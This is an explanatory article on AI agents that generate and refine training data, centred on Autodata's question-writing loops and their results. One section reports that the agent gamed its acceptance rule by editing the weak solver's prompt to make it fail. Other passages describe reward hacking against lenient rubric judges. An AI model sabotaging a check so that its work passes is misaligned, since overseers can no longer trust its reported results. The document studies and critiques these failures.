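# AI agents that generate, evaluate and refine training and benchmark data

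## What these systems do and the terms needed to follow them

Synthetic data is training or test data that a model writes, rather than data people write or collect. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups began giving the whole job of making this data to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs, call other models and choose its next step. The agent writes examples, measures their quality, works out what went wrong and changes its method before writing more.

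*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes one such cycle, applied to computer science papers. The agent reads a paper and writes a question about it. The first question usually asks for a high-level summary, and a small model answers it easily, so the model would learn little from it. After seeing the scores, the agent writes a new question with a different focus. Later questions ask about a particular step of an algorithm, a numerical claim, or what happened when the researchers removed one component of their system. The agent keeps a question once the small model struggles with it but a much larger model still answers it well, then goes on to the next paper.

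### The general loop

The challenger is the model that writes the question. The small model is the weak solver and the large model is the strong solver, and their scores measure how hard the question is. One model can fill both solver roles if it gets more computing time or extra information as the strong solver. The paper provides grounding, which means that the challenger bases its question on a supplied document instead of on memory alone. A judge, a language model that grades answers or data, scores the attempts. The student model is the one that will be trained on the finished data, and here it is also the weak solver.

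The agent first generates data using its current recipe, which is the set of prompts, code, sources and rules that govern how it writes the data. It then evaluates the data. It may check single examples for correctness and difficulty, or check whether a whole dataset is varied and whether a model improves by training on it. The agent draws lessons from these measurements, such as "summary questions are too easy", and writes them into a new recipe. This cycle, called the inner loop, repeats until the data meets a stopping rule or the budget runs out. Some systems add an outer loop that changes the agent itself, often by rewriting its harness, which is the prompts, tools and code around a model that make it work as an agent.

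How well these systems work depends mostly on how they measure data quality. An agent that revises its recipe to raise a score will produce more of whatever earns the score, including examples that exploit a lenient judge or a faulty test. Assessing any such system therefore requires knowing what check the agent uses to judge its data and how reliable that check is.

### Fixed pipelines, 2022 to 2025

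Earlier methods used the same procedure to generate every example. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern. It began with 175 tasks written by people as seed data, the existing examples a generator starts from. At each step, it prompted the language model GPT-3 to write new instructions after showing it eight others, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier. A new instruction entered the pool only if its wording did not overlap too much with any instruction already there. This process produced 52,445 instructions. Training GPT-3 on them raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference answers.

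That pipeline did not check whether answers were correct. One author reviewed 200 examples by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable and 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty examples were still useful for training because most were partly correct or at least had the right format.

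Grounding means giving the generator source material to work from. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) started from existing web documents, prompted a model to write an instruction that each document would answer, and then used the model to select the best pairs. *Source2Synth* (Lupidi, Gemmell and colleagues, 2024) built questions that need two Wikipedia articles. In the paper's example, the article on the Moon supplies the link "Apollo 11", the article on Neil Armstrong supplies a question about who commanded Apollo 11, and the model merges the two into one question. For questions about tables, the model wrote a database query and a program ran it, so the answer came from the table.

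Lupidi and colleagues also used a model's performance to decide which questions to keep. They trained an intermediate model on half of the data, had it attempt the other half, and discarded any question it failed three times. They kept 27% of the table questions. The model may fail a question because the reference answer is wrong or because the question is hard, and this filter can't distinguish between the two.

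Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), rewrites instructions mainly to make them harder. It began with 52,000 instructions that an earlier project had generated in the manner of Self-Instruct. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT rewrote every instruction using one of six operations picked at random. Five of these make an instruction harder, for instance by adding a constraint or more reasoning steps, and the sixth replaces it with a rarer one of similar difficulty. Simple rules discarded failed rewrites, such as those that ChatGPT answered with only a short apology, and returned the original instruction for another try in the next round. The pipeline ended with 250,000 instructions. It relied on ChatGPT's judgment of what was harder and never measured the student model that would train on them. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) reports cases where overly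 complex rewritten instructions lowered the performance of the models trained on them.

Two methods from 2025 put more work into each example. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to analyse the seed questions and plan a new one before writing it and solving it step by step. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written-out reasoning.) The model then answered the finished question several more times from scratch, and the researchers dropped the example if the majority answer differed from the one written with the question. A model of four billion parameters averaged 36.1% accuracy on four mathematics and science tests before training, 42.7% after training on plain Self-Instruct data, 53.0% with the reasoning step and 57.2% with the filter as well, though the filter had cut 5,000 examples to 2,926. Yu and colleagues assume that a rejected example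 is either mislabelled or too difficult, the same ambiguity as in *Source2Synth*. The same model also supplies both the reference answer and the votes, so a mistake it makes consistently will pass the filter.

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, gave the challenger tools so that it could explore a simulated shop or airline database before proposing a task. Each task came with a sample solution, three examples of failure, and a verifier, which is a program that decides by execution whether the task is done. A task was kept only if its verifier accepted the solution and rejected all three failures. When Zhou and colleagues required only a working solution, impossible tasks became rarer, but more of the remaining verifiers were too lenient, and some passed an agent that had done nothing. Adding the failure examples removed those verifiers. The remaining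 flawed tasks had missing information that running code can't detect, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" that doesn't specify which order. With an eight-billion-parameter model as challenger, 5.2% of tasks passed every filter, and training on such tasks raised the same model's average success rate on existing tests from 12.0% to 23.5%.

All of these methods filter what the generator produces, whereas revising the recipe changes what it produces. If 5% of tasks pass a filter, about 5% of the next thousand will pass too, because the challenger gets no information about the failures. Filtering can also concentrate a flaw. Lenient verifiers, for example, were uncommon among all tasks but common among those that passed. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) makes a related criticism of Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, that they treat every seed alike even when the student would gain more from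 a harder, easier or different task.

### How a student model learns from the data

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce a supplied answer word by word. It needs an answer for every question, and the student will imitate a wrong answer as readily as a right one. (Repeated training on model output can also degrade a model over generations, which researchers call model collapse.)

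In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. When a result can be checked, a verifier supplies the reward. For open-ended questions, a judge scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Zhou and colleagues point out that with rewards of 0 and 1, the most basic form of reinforcement learning amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the student's own successful attempts.

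Many of the systems of 2025 and 2026 train with GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The student attempts the same question several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of the group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the usual formula for an attempt's "advantage", the number that sets how strongly training pushes toward or away from it:

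advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the student attempts a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations set every advantage to zero, and the student learns nothing from the question. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and each success has a larger effect than each failure.

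*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents a group of eight failed attempts. Four used up their length allowance without running any code, a fifth ran out after one failed call, and three ran code until they reached the turn limit and settled on a flawed algorithm. A teacher could give detailed feedback on these failures, but GRPO assigns all eight an advantage of zero.

How often a group of attempts contains both successes and failures depends on the pass rate, the share of a student's attempts at a task that succeed. If the pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability for a group of eight is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is over 99% at a pass rate of 50%, about a third at 5%, and about one in thirteen at 1%. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to set a working range of pass rates from 20% to 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both and so give a signal. Rubric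 scores allow partial credit, which makes exact ties less common, but attempts that all score zero still tie.

One remedy, used by *DAPO* (2025), is to drop every question on which the attempts all succeed or all fail, since these give no training signal, and keep sampling until the batch is full. This saves training effort, but it cannot supply questions that the pool lacks, and the pool runs short of useful questions as the student improves. In a simulation with 6,000 questions and groups of eight attempts, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows the share of groups without a signal rising toward one as the simulated student masters its questions. For problems that a student practically never solves, which it calls the "dead zone", *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) proposes showing the student the opening of a reference solution, with a longer opening for a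 harder problem. An agent can also address the lack of signal by writing new questions that match the student's current level.

### What makes an example good

*What Makes Good Agentic Data?*, a survey published in August 2026, names accuracy, complexity and diversity (ACE) as the three properties of good data. Accuracy comes first because an example is admissible only if its task, environment, recorded attempt and success test agree with one another. Complexity is difficulty relative to a specified learner and the conditions under which it works. Diversity means that the data covers many behaviours without redundancy, which even a large dataset can easily fail to do.

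*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a pipeline that estimates the solvability, difficulty and novelty of computer-use tasks. Several different agents attempt each task. A success is evidence that the task is solvable, the success rate indicates difficulty, and a separate gate favors proposals that least resemble the tasks already accepted. But these measurements depend on each other. A success counts as evidence only if the verifier is right, so the pipeline adds judges to review the attempts. When every agent fails, the task may be very hard or it may be broken. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps making questions harder until a strong web-browsing agent fails. The same doubt applies to this method, because failure alone is weak evidence that a question is good.

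Training questions and benchmark questions also need different difficulty. A training question should be in the middle range for one student, while a benchmark has to separate models from one another and so needs questions at many levels. Suppose a small model solves a question in none of eight attempts, a medium model in four and a large model in all eight. Under GRPO the question is useless for training the small or large model, but in a benchmark it separates all three. *WizardLM* introduced a test of 218 instructions with difficulty spread fairly evenly, which showed a reversal that a mostly easy test would have missed. Human graders preferred ChatGPT overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred *WizardLM* on the hardest instructions, by 42.9% to 35.0%.

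A benchmark also has to resemble the work it is meant to represent. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic tests of tool-using agents, scores the tests on validity, diversity and fidelity (closeness to real data). Training data can be useful with less fidelity. Zhou and colleagues' synthetic tasks differed strikingly from the real test tasks, but the student still improved on the real ones. If a benchmark differs that much from real use, its scores may rank models on the wrong skill, and this would not be apparent from a model's high score.

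## Autodata: an agent that writes, tests and rewrites questions

FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, published the Autodata paper in June 2026. In it, Kulikov and colleagues tested Agentic Self-Instruct, an implementation of the inner loop that keeps a question if the strong solver answers it well and the weak solver does not. They used it on computer science papers, legal documents, and mathematics problems whose answers are objects such as matrices or sets. The first drafts were too easy in computer science and too hard in law, and the same loop had to correct both problems.

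### The loop, step by step

The main agent, or orchestrator, runs the process and instructs the other models. In the computer science experiment, Kimi-K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the orchestrator, the challenger and the judge. Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion parameters, is both the weak solver and the student. The strong solver is Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger.

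A round has five steps:

1. The challenger reads the whole paper and writes a short context, one question, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria. Most criteria add points for a specific technical insight, and three to five subtract points for a specific reasoning error.
2. A judge looks for faults in the question itself. It rejects the question if the context gives away the answer, if recall is enough to answer it, or if the rubric is badly formed.
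3. The weak solver attempts the question three times. It sees the context and the question but not the paper. The judge grades each attempt, criterion by criterion.
4. If the weak solver scores low enough, the strong solver also makes three attempts. This order avoids running the large model on questions that have already failed.
5. The orchestrator applies the acceptance rule and either keeps the question or tells the challenger what went wrong.

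The rule requires the strong solver to average at least 0.65, the weak solver to average below 0.5, and the gap between them to be at least 20 percentage points. A good score from the strong solver suggests that the question has an answer and that the rubric rewards it. A low score from the weak solver means that the student has something to learn. The gap condition matters only when both scores are near their limits. For example, a question with a weak score of 0.48 and a strong score of 0.66 meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The orchestrator's prompt, in an appendix of the paper, has looser limits than the main text. It allows the weak solver to average up to 0.65 and requires only 0.60 from the strong one.

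After a failed round, the orchestrator sends the challenger every question it has tried on that paper, sorted by reason for failure. Questions that were too easy come with the weak solver's score. Questions that the strong solver also struggled with come with both scores and the gap, and questions that failed the quality check come with the judge's objection. The orchestrator then asks for a new question from a different angle, rather than a revision of a rejected one. The challenger starts each new paper without this list.

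An earlier blog post by Kulikov and colleagues follows one computer science paper through six rounds. The first five questions failed, and the orchestrator used those failures to guide the next request. The sixth question came with a rubric of 12 criteria. The orchestrator accepted it after the weak solver averaged 48% and the strong solver 93%, a gap of 45 points. The Autodata paper's rule would have excluded the question if the weak solver had scored 50%, and under the printed prompt the orchestrator would have rejected it as trivial if the strong solver had scored 95%.

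*CalibForge* (2026) applies a similar rule to tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands at a terminal. It keeps a task if a designated stronger solver passes the task's tests and a weaker one fails them, and the authoring agent revises tasks after reading what the solvers did. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on such tasks scored 3.14 points higher than its starting version on SWE-bench Pro, an existing test of software repair. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) also kept tasks on which a stronger model clearly outscored a weaker one, but found that unstable infrastructure had caused some of the gaps. A solver whose connection drops gets a low score on any question. To guard against this, the Autodata prompts tell the orchestrator to repeat an evaluation after a solver error instead of blaming the question.

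### Computer science papers: first drafts that were too easy

Kulikov and colleagues ran the loop on more than 10,000 papers from 2022 onwards in S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers. The loop produced an accepted question for about 2,800 of them. A final quality check removed questions that relied on references to the unseen paper, gave too little context or had malformed rubrics, which left 1,300. All 2,800 questions had already been through a quality check inside the loop, so removing more than half of them means either that the final check was stricter or that the earlier one misses many faults.

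An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and some papers needed more than ten. Of 880 rounds that failed before an acceptance, 80% produced a question that was too easy for the weak solver, and 13% produced one that even the strong solver couldn't answer reliably.

The baseline was CoT Self-Instruct, the single-pass method in which a model reasons before it writes a question. On its questions, the weak solver averaged 0.677 and the strong solver, a model a hundred times larger, averaged 0.696. The gap was only 0.019, so these questions hardly measured ability. On the questions from the loop, the averages were 0.458 and 0.772, a gap of 0.314. The extra difficulty didn't come from longer questions or rubrics, since the new questions were shorter (619 characters against 723) and both sets of rubrics had about 13 criteria.

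The rule admits only questions with a gap of at least 20 points, so any set that passes it will have a large average gap. The larger gap is therefore not evidence of quality in itself. Some questions may also have passed because the weak solver happened to do badly in its three attempts, but a later result is evidence against this. When the untrained 4B model attempted a sample of 100 accepted questions again, as part of the training experiment, it averaged 0.366, which is lower than before.

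For that experiment, Kulikov and colleagues trained two copies of the 4B model with GRPO, each on about 1,300 questions from a different source. They held out 100 questions from each source as a test. Kimi-K2.6 graded the answers in both training and testing. The scores below, taken after 200 training steps, are averages over three attempts.

| Model | Test of single-pass questions | Test of questions from the loop |
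|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| 4B, trained on single-pass questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| 4B, trained on questions from the loop | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The result on the single-pass test is more informative. If each dataset had only taught the student its own style of question, the model trained on single-pass questions should have won there, but it lost by about five points. It lost by 13 points on the harder test, but that test favors the other model, which had trained on questions of the same kind. The experiment had no outside test. Kimi wrote all the questions and rubrics and graded all the answers.

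### Legal documents: first drafts that were too hard

The second experiment drew on court opinions and other public documents from the Pile of Law collection. This time, the single-pass questions were too hard for the weak solver, which averaged 0.159 against the strong solver's 0.717. The rule from the computer science task would have accepted most of these questions, since the average gap was 0.558. But on many of them, the weak solver scored zero on at least four of its five attempts, which left little or no training signal for GRPO.

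Kulikov and colleagues therefore changed both the challenger and the loop's decision rule. An extra agent, the extractor, first reads the document and judges whether it contains a legal principle that could apply to other facts. The prompt's example is that an uncorroborated anonymous emergency call does not justify a police stop. The challenger then invents a client whose problem the document's principle would govern and writes the question in the voice of that client, who doesn't know about the original case. A solver therefore has to apply the law to new facts and can't rely only on remembering the opinion.

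A more flexible judge replaces the fixed thresholds. It receives the scores from five attempts by the weak solver and three by the strong solver, broken down by criterion and by legal skill. It must describe what each solver did, explain the gap between their scores, list faults in the rubric and rate the question's suitability for GRPO as high, medium or low. Then it accepts the question or sends it back with a specific suggestion, such as asking solvers to apply a court's ruling step by step instead of relying on recall.

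The judge's main task is to distinguish two kinds of gap. Sometimes the weak solver reasons badly about facts it has been given, which training can improve. At other times the rubric requires a particular statute that the weak solver has never learned. This second kind is labeled a "knowledge ceiling" in the prompt, and the remedy is to drop the criteria that depend on recall. If the judge is unsure which kind it is seeing, it is instructed to send the question back. It must also check for fewer criteria, lower weights and vaguer wording from one round to the next, because the challenger could raise the weak solver's scores simply by loosening the rubric.

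The accepted questions were easier for the weak solver, which averaged 0.283, while the strong solver's average barely changed, at 0.698, so the gap between them narrowed from 0.558 to 0.415. The average standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on the same question rose from 7.93 to 12.63 points.

A wider spread of scores often gives GRPO more to learn from, but not always. Suppose five attempts score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40%. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 16, so the one success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. The student learns to imitate the success, but not which failures were closer to correct. Now suppose the attempts score 10, 20, 30, 35 and 45%. The mean is 28 and the standard deviation is about 12, so the advantages run from −1.5 to +1.4. The standard deviation is smaller, but each attempt gets a different advantage, so the student learns how all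 five rank. The average standard deviation is therefore only a rough guide to how much the student can learn from a set of questions. Its rise in the legal data is an improvement mainly because so many of the original questions had produced only zeros.

*SynCo* (2026), a system in which one model writes tasks for another, the student, gives independent evidence that harder questions are not necessarily more useful. It compares the task writer's forecasts of difficulty with the student's actual results. Among tasks forecast to be learnable, the student succeeded every time on 53.0% and failed every time on 30.2%. Among tasks forecast to be hard, the figures were 39.9% and 44.1%. About 16% of tasks in each group had mixed results, so making tasks harder had mostly replaced consistent success with consistent failure. This is a reason to run the student on each question, as the Autodata loop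 does, rather than rely on a model's forecast of its difficulty.

#### The results on an outside test

The legal experiment has a test that Kimi didn't write, taken from *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). *PRBench* collected 500 legal tasks from professionals with law degrees, who based them on their own work and their clients' questions. The hardest 250 form a separate subset. The professionals also wrote the rubrics, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the validity judgments they checked. In a trial on 101 law and finance tasks, the better language-model judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other.

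Kulikov and colleagues trained the 4B model on 2,800 questions from each source, again using Kimi to supply the reward. They then had Kimi and GPT-5 grade the same test answers.

| Model | All legal tasks, GPT-5 | All legal tasks, Kimi | Hard subset, GPT-5 | Hard subset, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.280 | 0.245 | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| 397B, untrained | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.277 | 0.226 |
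| 4B, trained on single-pass questions | 0.377 | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.233 |
| 4B, trained on questions from the loop | 0.441 | 0.393 | 0.315 | 0.266 |

With GPT-5 as grader instead of Kimi, the advantage of the loop's questions over single-pass questions on the full set rose from 0.050 to 0.064. It should have shrunk if the student had merely learned to exploit Kimi's particular weaknesses.

The loop accounts for only part of the small model's win over the large one. By GPT-5's grades, training on ordinary single-pass questions raised the 4B model's score from 0.280 to 0.377, and the loop added another 0.064. On the hard subset, as graded by Kimi, the model trained on single-pass questions also scored slightly higher than the 397B model. The comparison also doesn't show that the small model knows more law, because it had practiced writing legal answers for a rubric and the large model had not.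 A 397B model with the same training might well have kept its lead.

The test was less independent of the training data than it first appears. The challenger's prompt describes PRBench's style, states that top models usually earn 35 to 40% of the available credit, and gives the two untrained solvers' PRBench scores from the table above, 24.5% and 35.8%, as "calibration anchors". The prompt doesn't reveal the test questions, and the baseline may have had the same help, since Kulikov and colleagues write that both datasets came from the same challenger. But only the loop shortened the questions, from 1,569 characters to 900 on average, which made them more like PRBench's short prompts. The orchestrator's instructions include a fixed rule to send back any question over 1,000 characters, regardless of the judge's assessment, although the paper describes the shorter questions as a by-product of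 the judge's feedback and their resemblance to PRBench's prompts as incidental. Some of the gain on PRBench may come from this closer match in format.

### Mathematical objects: a small gain

The third experiment started from a collection of 248,000 mathematics and physics problems that Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) had generated in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. The answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which are harder to guess than a number or a multiple-choice option. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions of this kind, the scores of leading models fell by 10 to 20%.

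Autodata uses these problems both as the baseline and as examples for the challenger. The orchestrator starts three to five challengers in parallel, picks the most promising candidate problems and has each solver attempt each one four times. Answers here are either right or wrong, so the rule requires the weak solver to succeed at most once and the strong solver at least three times.

Four attempts can be an unreliable test of a problem's difficulty. The accepted problems should be ones that the weak solver gets right no more than a quarter of the time, but on fresh attempts at held-out problems from the loop, the untrained 4B model averaged 52.4% and solved 81.1% of them at least once in eight tries. The rule therefore didn't select for the difficulty it specified. Chance explains some of this. A problem that the weak solver gets right half the time has a 5 in 16 chance, about 31%, of yielding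 at most one success in four attempts, so a loop that tests many candidates will accept many such problems. The orchestrator's instructions also count an empty answer as a failure unless the connection was at fault, so some problems may have passed because the weak solver didn't finish. The problems are still useful for training, since a pass rate near 50% suits GRPO well.

Kulikov and colleagues trained the 4B model on 9,000 problems from the existing collection, 9,000 from the loop, or both sets together. Before this training, the model scored 68.7% on held-out problems from both sources. Training on the existing problems raised the score by 2.42 points, training on the loop's problems by 3.20, and training on both sets by 2.70.

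The outside test is a benchmark that Aggarwal and colleagues drew from four existing sources. The untrained model scored 50.43% on it. Training on the existing problems added 0.67 points, training on the loop's problems added 1.04, and training on both added 0.74. The loop's problems therefore added 0.37 points more than the existing ones, equivalent to about eight more correct answers on 2,113 problems. Two training runs on the same data could easily differ by that much. The order reversed when the measure was the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, which rose 0.52 points with the existing problems and 0.37 with the loop's. It is therefore uncertain whether the loop's advantage in mathematics extends beyond the kind of problem it writes.

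Part of the explanation may be that the student had little left to gain from this material. Qwen3.5-4B could already solve many of the problems, whereas four earlier models that Aggarwal and colleagues trained on the same collection showed average improvements of 7 to 18% on the benchmark.

Much of the improvement also came from finishing answers within the length limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). The untrained model hit this limit in 23.75% of its attempts on the held-out problems. That share fell to 4.09% after training on the loop's problems and to 10.00% after training on the existing ones. The researchers looked at 945 answers to the loop's held-out problems that went from wrong to right. In 54.8% of them, the untrained model ran out of tokens and the trained model did not. In 41.1%, both models finished and the trained one reasoned better. For the model trained on the existing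 problems, 47.8% of the corrected answers came from finishing within the limit.

Reaching an answer with fewer tokens is an improvement and makes the model cheaper to run, but it isn't the same as learning harder mathematics. On the outside benchmark, the share of unfinished answers fell by 15 points while accuracy rose by only one point. Most of the newly completed answers must still have been wrong, unless the student got worse at problems it used to finish.

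### Feedback or repeated tries

In all three experiments the competing datasets were the same size, apart from the doubled set in mathematics, but no baseline matched Autodata in the computing power used to generate it. A single-pass question took one round, while an accepted question took an average of 6.59 rounds in computer science and 4.98 in law. These figures exclude papers that never produced an accepted question, which made up more than 70% of the total in computer science. If those papers took as many rounds as the successful ones, the computer science run used about 66,000 rounds to produce 1,300 questions, or about 50 per question.

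Kulikov and colleagues describe the method as a way to turn computing power into better training data, so using more of it is not in itself an objection. The missing comparison matters because the loop both tells the challenger about past failures and tries again until a question passes the test. A simpler method would skip the feedback, write seven or so questions on each paper independently, run both solvers on all of them and keep one that meets the rule. No baseline did this. If such a filter produced equally good data, the orchestrator's analysis and feedback would be adding nothing.

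If feedback made no difference, each round would have the same chance of success. The computer science average of 6.59 rounds is consistent with a constant chance of about 15%, but it is equally consistent with a challenger that learns from feedback. For the legal questions, an average of 4.98 rounds with a constant chance would mean that about 20% of the accepted questions had passed in the first round. Only about 2% did, so later rounds must have succeeded much more often than first rounds. That suggests that the feedback helped, although some of the help may have been trivial. The limit was 1,000 characters and single-pass questions averaged 1,569, so many first drafts would have failed on length alone, and the challenger only needed to be told that they were too long.

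The legal datasets also differ in their source documents. The loop's 2,800 questions came from documents on which it had succeeded, while the baseline's 2,800 were drawn at random from 5,700 usable questions. Some documents probably yield better questions than others, and the loop would select those documents even if its feedback did nothing to improve the questions.

### One model as author, judge and reward

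Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, graded the solvers' answers against them, and supplied the reward in training. An error in its reading of a paper can therefore carry into the reference answer, the rubric and the grades. The strong solver gives some protection because it comes from a different model family. If a rubric is wrong, a good answer should score badly against it, and the rule should reject the question. This protection fails if the strong solver makes the same error as Kimi.

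Judges are known to favor their own answers. In tests where a program could check each criterion, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own. This bias has little direct effect on Autodata, where Kimi grades answers from Qwen models. The danger in Autodata is that a student trained against one judge for hundreds of steps learns which faults that judge fails to catch.

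Two studies show this happening. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and regularly had a stronger judge grade its answers to a separate test. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

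Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak training judge with a strong one and checked both against a panel of three leading models. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly judged the student to have met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

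Kimi-K2.6 is far more capable than the weak judges in these studies, so the milder result is probably the better guide. The computer science experiment is still vulnerable because only the judge used in training graded its tests. The legal experiment is less vulnerable because it used GPT-5 as a grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-5 in that role, it agreed with the majority of the panel on about 93% of criteria.

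A second grader using the same rubric cannot detect faults in that rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to its untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, so the model had learned to include more.

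Autodata's and PRBench's rubrics both subtract points for errors, which should reduce this effect. But GPT-5 graded the legal answers against PRBench's rubrics, and Kulikov and colleagues report no comparison without a rubric. The gain on PRBench is good evidence that the student covers more of what lawyers listed as important, but whether a lawyer would prefer its answers as a whole is still unknown.

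### Cheating, narrow questions and the limits of checking one at a time

Kulikov and colleagues found that the agent sometimes cheated by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. The acceptance rule depends on the gap between the two solvers' scores, and sabotaging one solver widens that gap as effectively as writing a better question. A question accepted this way could be trivially easy, and its recorded scores would not show it.

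The researchers responded by restricting the agent. The published prompts require it to test questions through a fixed evaluation program. In the mathematics task, they also forbid it from starting its own solvers, guessing how a solver would behave or rounding a result in its favor. Kulikov and colleagues call this a partial solution and plan stronger safeguards that would give the agent more freedom. They don't report how often the cheating occurred.

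An agent can also satisfy the rule with a poor question without cheating. Some of the computer science questions and rubrics depended too heavily on specific experimental numbers from the paper and didn't test reasoning that would apply elsewhere. The loop encourages such questions by rejecting broad ones, which the weak solver can answer. This pushes the challenger toward details that are hard for a small model to produce, such as a reported accuracy figure. Neither solver sees the paper, so the large model may do better partly because it remembers more of the published literature. The gap between the solvers' scores would then reflect memory, and the student would be training on questions it could answer only by knowing the paper. The quality judge is supposed to reject questions that need only recall, but some got through.

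The loop also checks each question separately, never the dataset as a whole, so a thousand questions could each pass the rule and still exercise the same few skills. Taking each question from a different paper adds some variety in subject matter, but it protects against this repetition less than it seems to. *Occamy-1.0* reports that tasks built from one underlying structure can look varied while posing essentially the same problem. Real variation in the files, requests and grading criteria predicted which tasks would separate a strong model from a weak one better than the assigned difficulty level did.

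For the mathematics data, Kulikov and colleagues had Kimi sort a sample of 687 finished problems by type. It classed 52% as mainly reasoning, 28% as mixed and 20% as mainly knowledge, including 46 problems that required only a fact or definition. The agent never used this classification to change what it wrote next. As a next step, they propose that the agent generate questions in batches and study each batch before starting another, so that it could notice when its questions were becoming too similar.

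## Autodata's outer loop: improving the agent that writes the data

The inner loop changes the question from round to round but leaves the agent's human-written prompts unchanged. Kulikov and colleagues also tested an outer loop that edits those prompts as code. It keeps an edit if the agent then produces more questions on which the strong solver clearly beats the weak one.

### The nested algorithm

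The outer loop maintains a population of candidate prompts, each a set of changes to the original version. Kimi-K2.6 works at both levels. It runs the inner loop, diagnoses the failures and edits the prompts. The experiment used 50 training papers and 25 validation papers, all in computer science. One iteration has seven steps:

1. Pick a parent prompt from the population at random, with better odds for prompts that have scored well.
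2. Run the agent with this prompt on a small batch of training papers. This means running the whole inner loop on every paper and recording all the exchanges and scores.
3. Have a model read these records and write a diagnosis of the recurring failures.
4. Have a coding agent read the diagnosis, the log of earlier iterations and the current prompt, then edit the prompt.
5. Run both the parent and the edited prompt on the validation papers.
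6. Add the edited prompt to the population only if it scores strictly higher than its parent.
7. Write a summary of the outcome into the log for later iterations.

In step 1, the probability of picking a candidate as a parent is proportional to exp(score/T). The temperature T, which sets how strongly the rule favors high scores, is 0.1. A candidate scoring 0.796 is therefore exp(0.175/0.1), or about 5.8, times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.621. Even one extra success in 25 makes a candidate about 1.5 times as likely to be picked. With T = 1, the ratio between the candidates scoring 0.796 and 0.621 would be only 1.2.

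### The result and the four changes

To count as a success, a question had to meet the limits in the orchestrator's prompt, which were looser than the rule for the training data. The weak solver could average up to 65%, and none of its attempts could score above 75%.

The loop ran for 233 iterations and accepted 126 edits. Of the questions written for validation papers, 62.1% met the criteria with the original prompt and 79.6% with the best evolved prompt.

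The diagnoses identified two main causes of failure. The weak solver earned credit with generic answers, and badly formatted rubrics disrupted the grading. The edits made four changes:

- Questions must test knowledge specific to the paper. The challenger has to ask itself whether a solver could answer without reading the paper and, if so, treat the question as too easy.
- The context may describe the problem and the setup, but never the paper's solution.
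- Rubrics may contain only positive weights, with a maximum of 7. Criteria that subtracted points had often misfired and lowered the strong solver's score.
- Rubrics must follow a strict format. Some earlier ones gave a weight as the text "+8" instead of the number 8, which made the evaluation fail.

The last change is a bug fix, so part of the improvement may come from questions that were already good enough but had rubrics the grading program couldn't read.

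### Why the April baseline was 12.8%

In their April blog post, Kulikov and colleagues reported a rise from 12.8% to 42.4%. The later paper lists the same models and the same numbers of iterations, accepted edits and papers, which suggests that both describe one search measured in two ways. Only the paper mentions the 100 validation samples and the six-hour limit per session.

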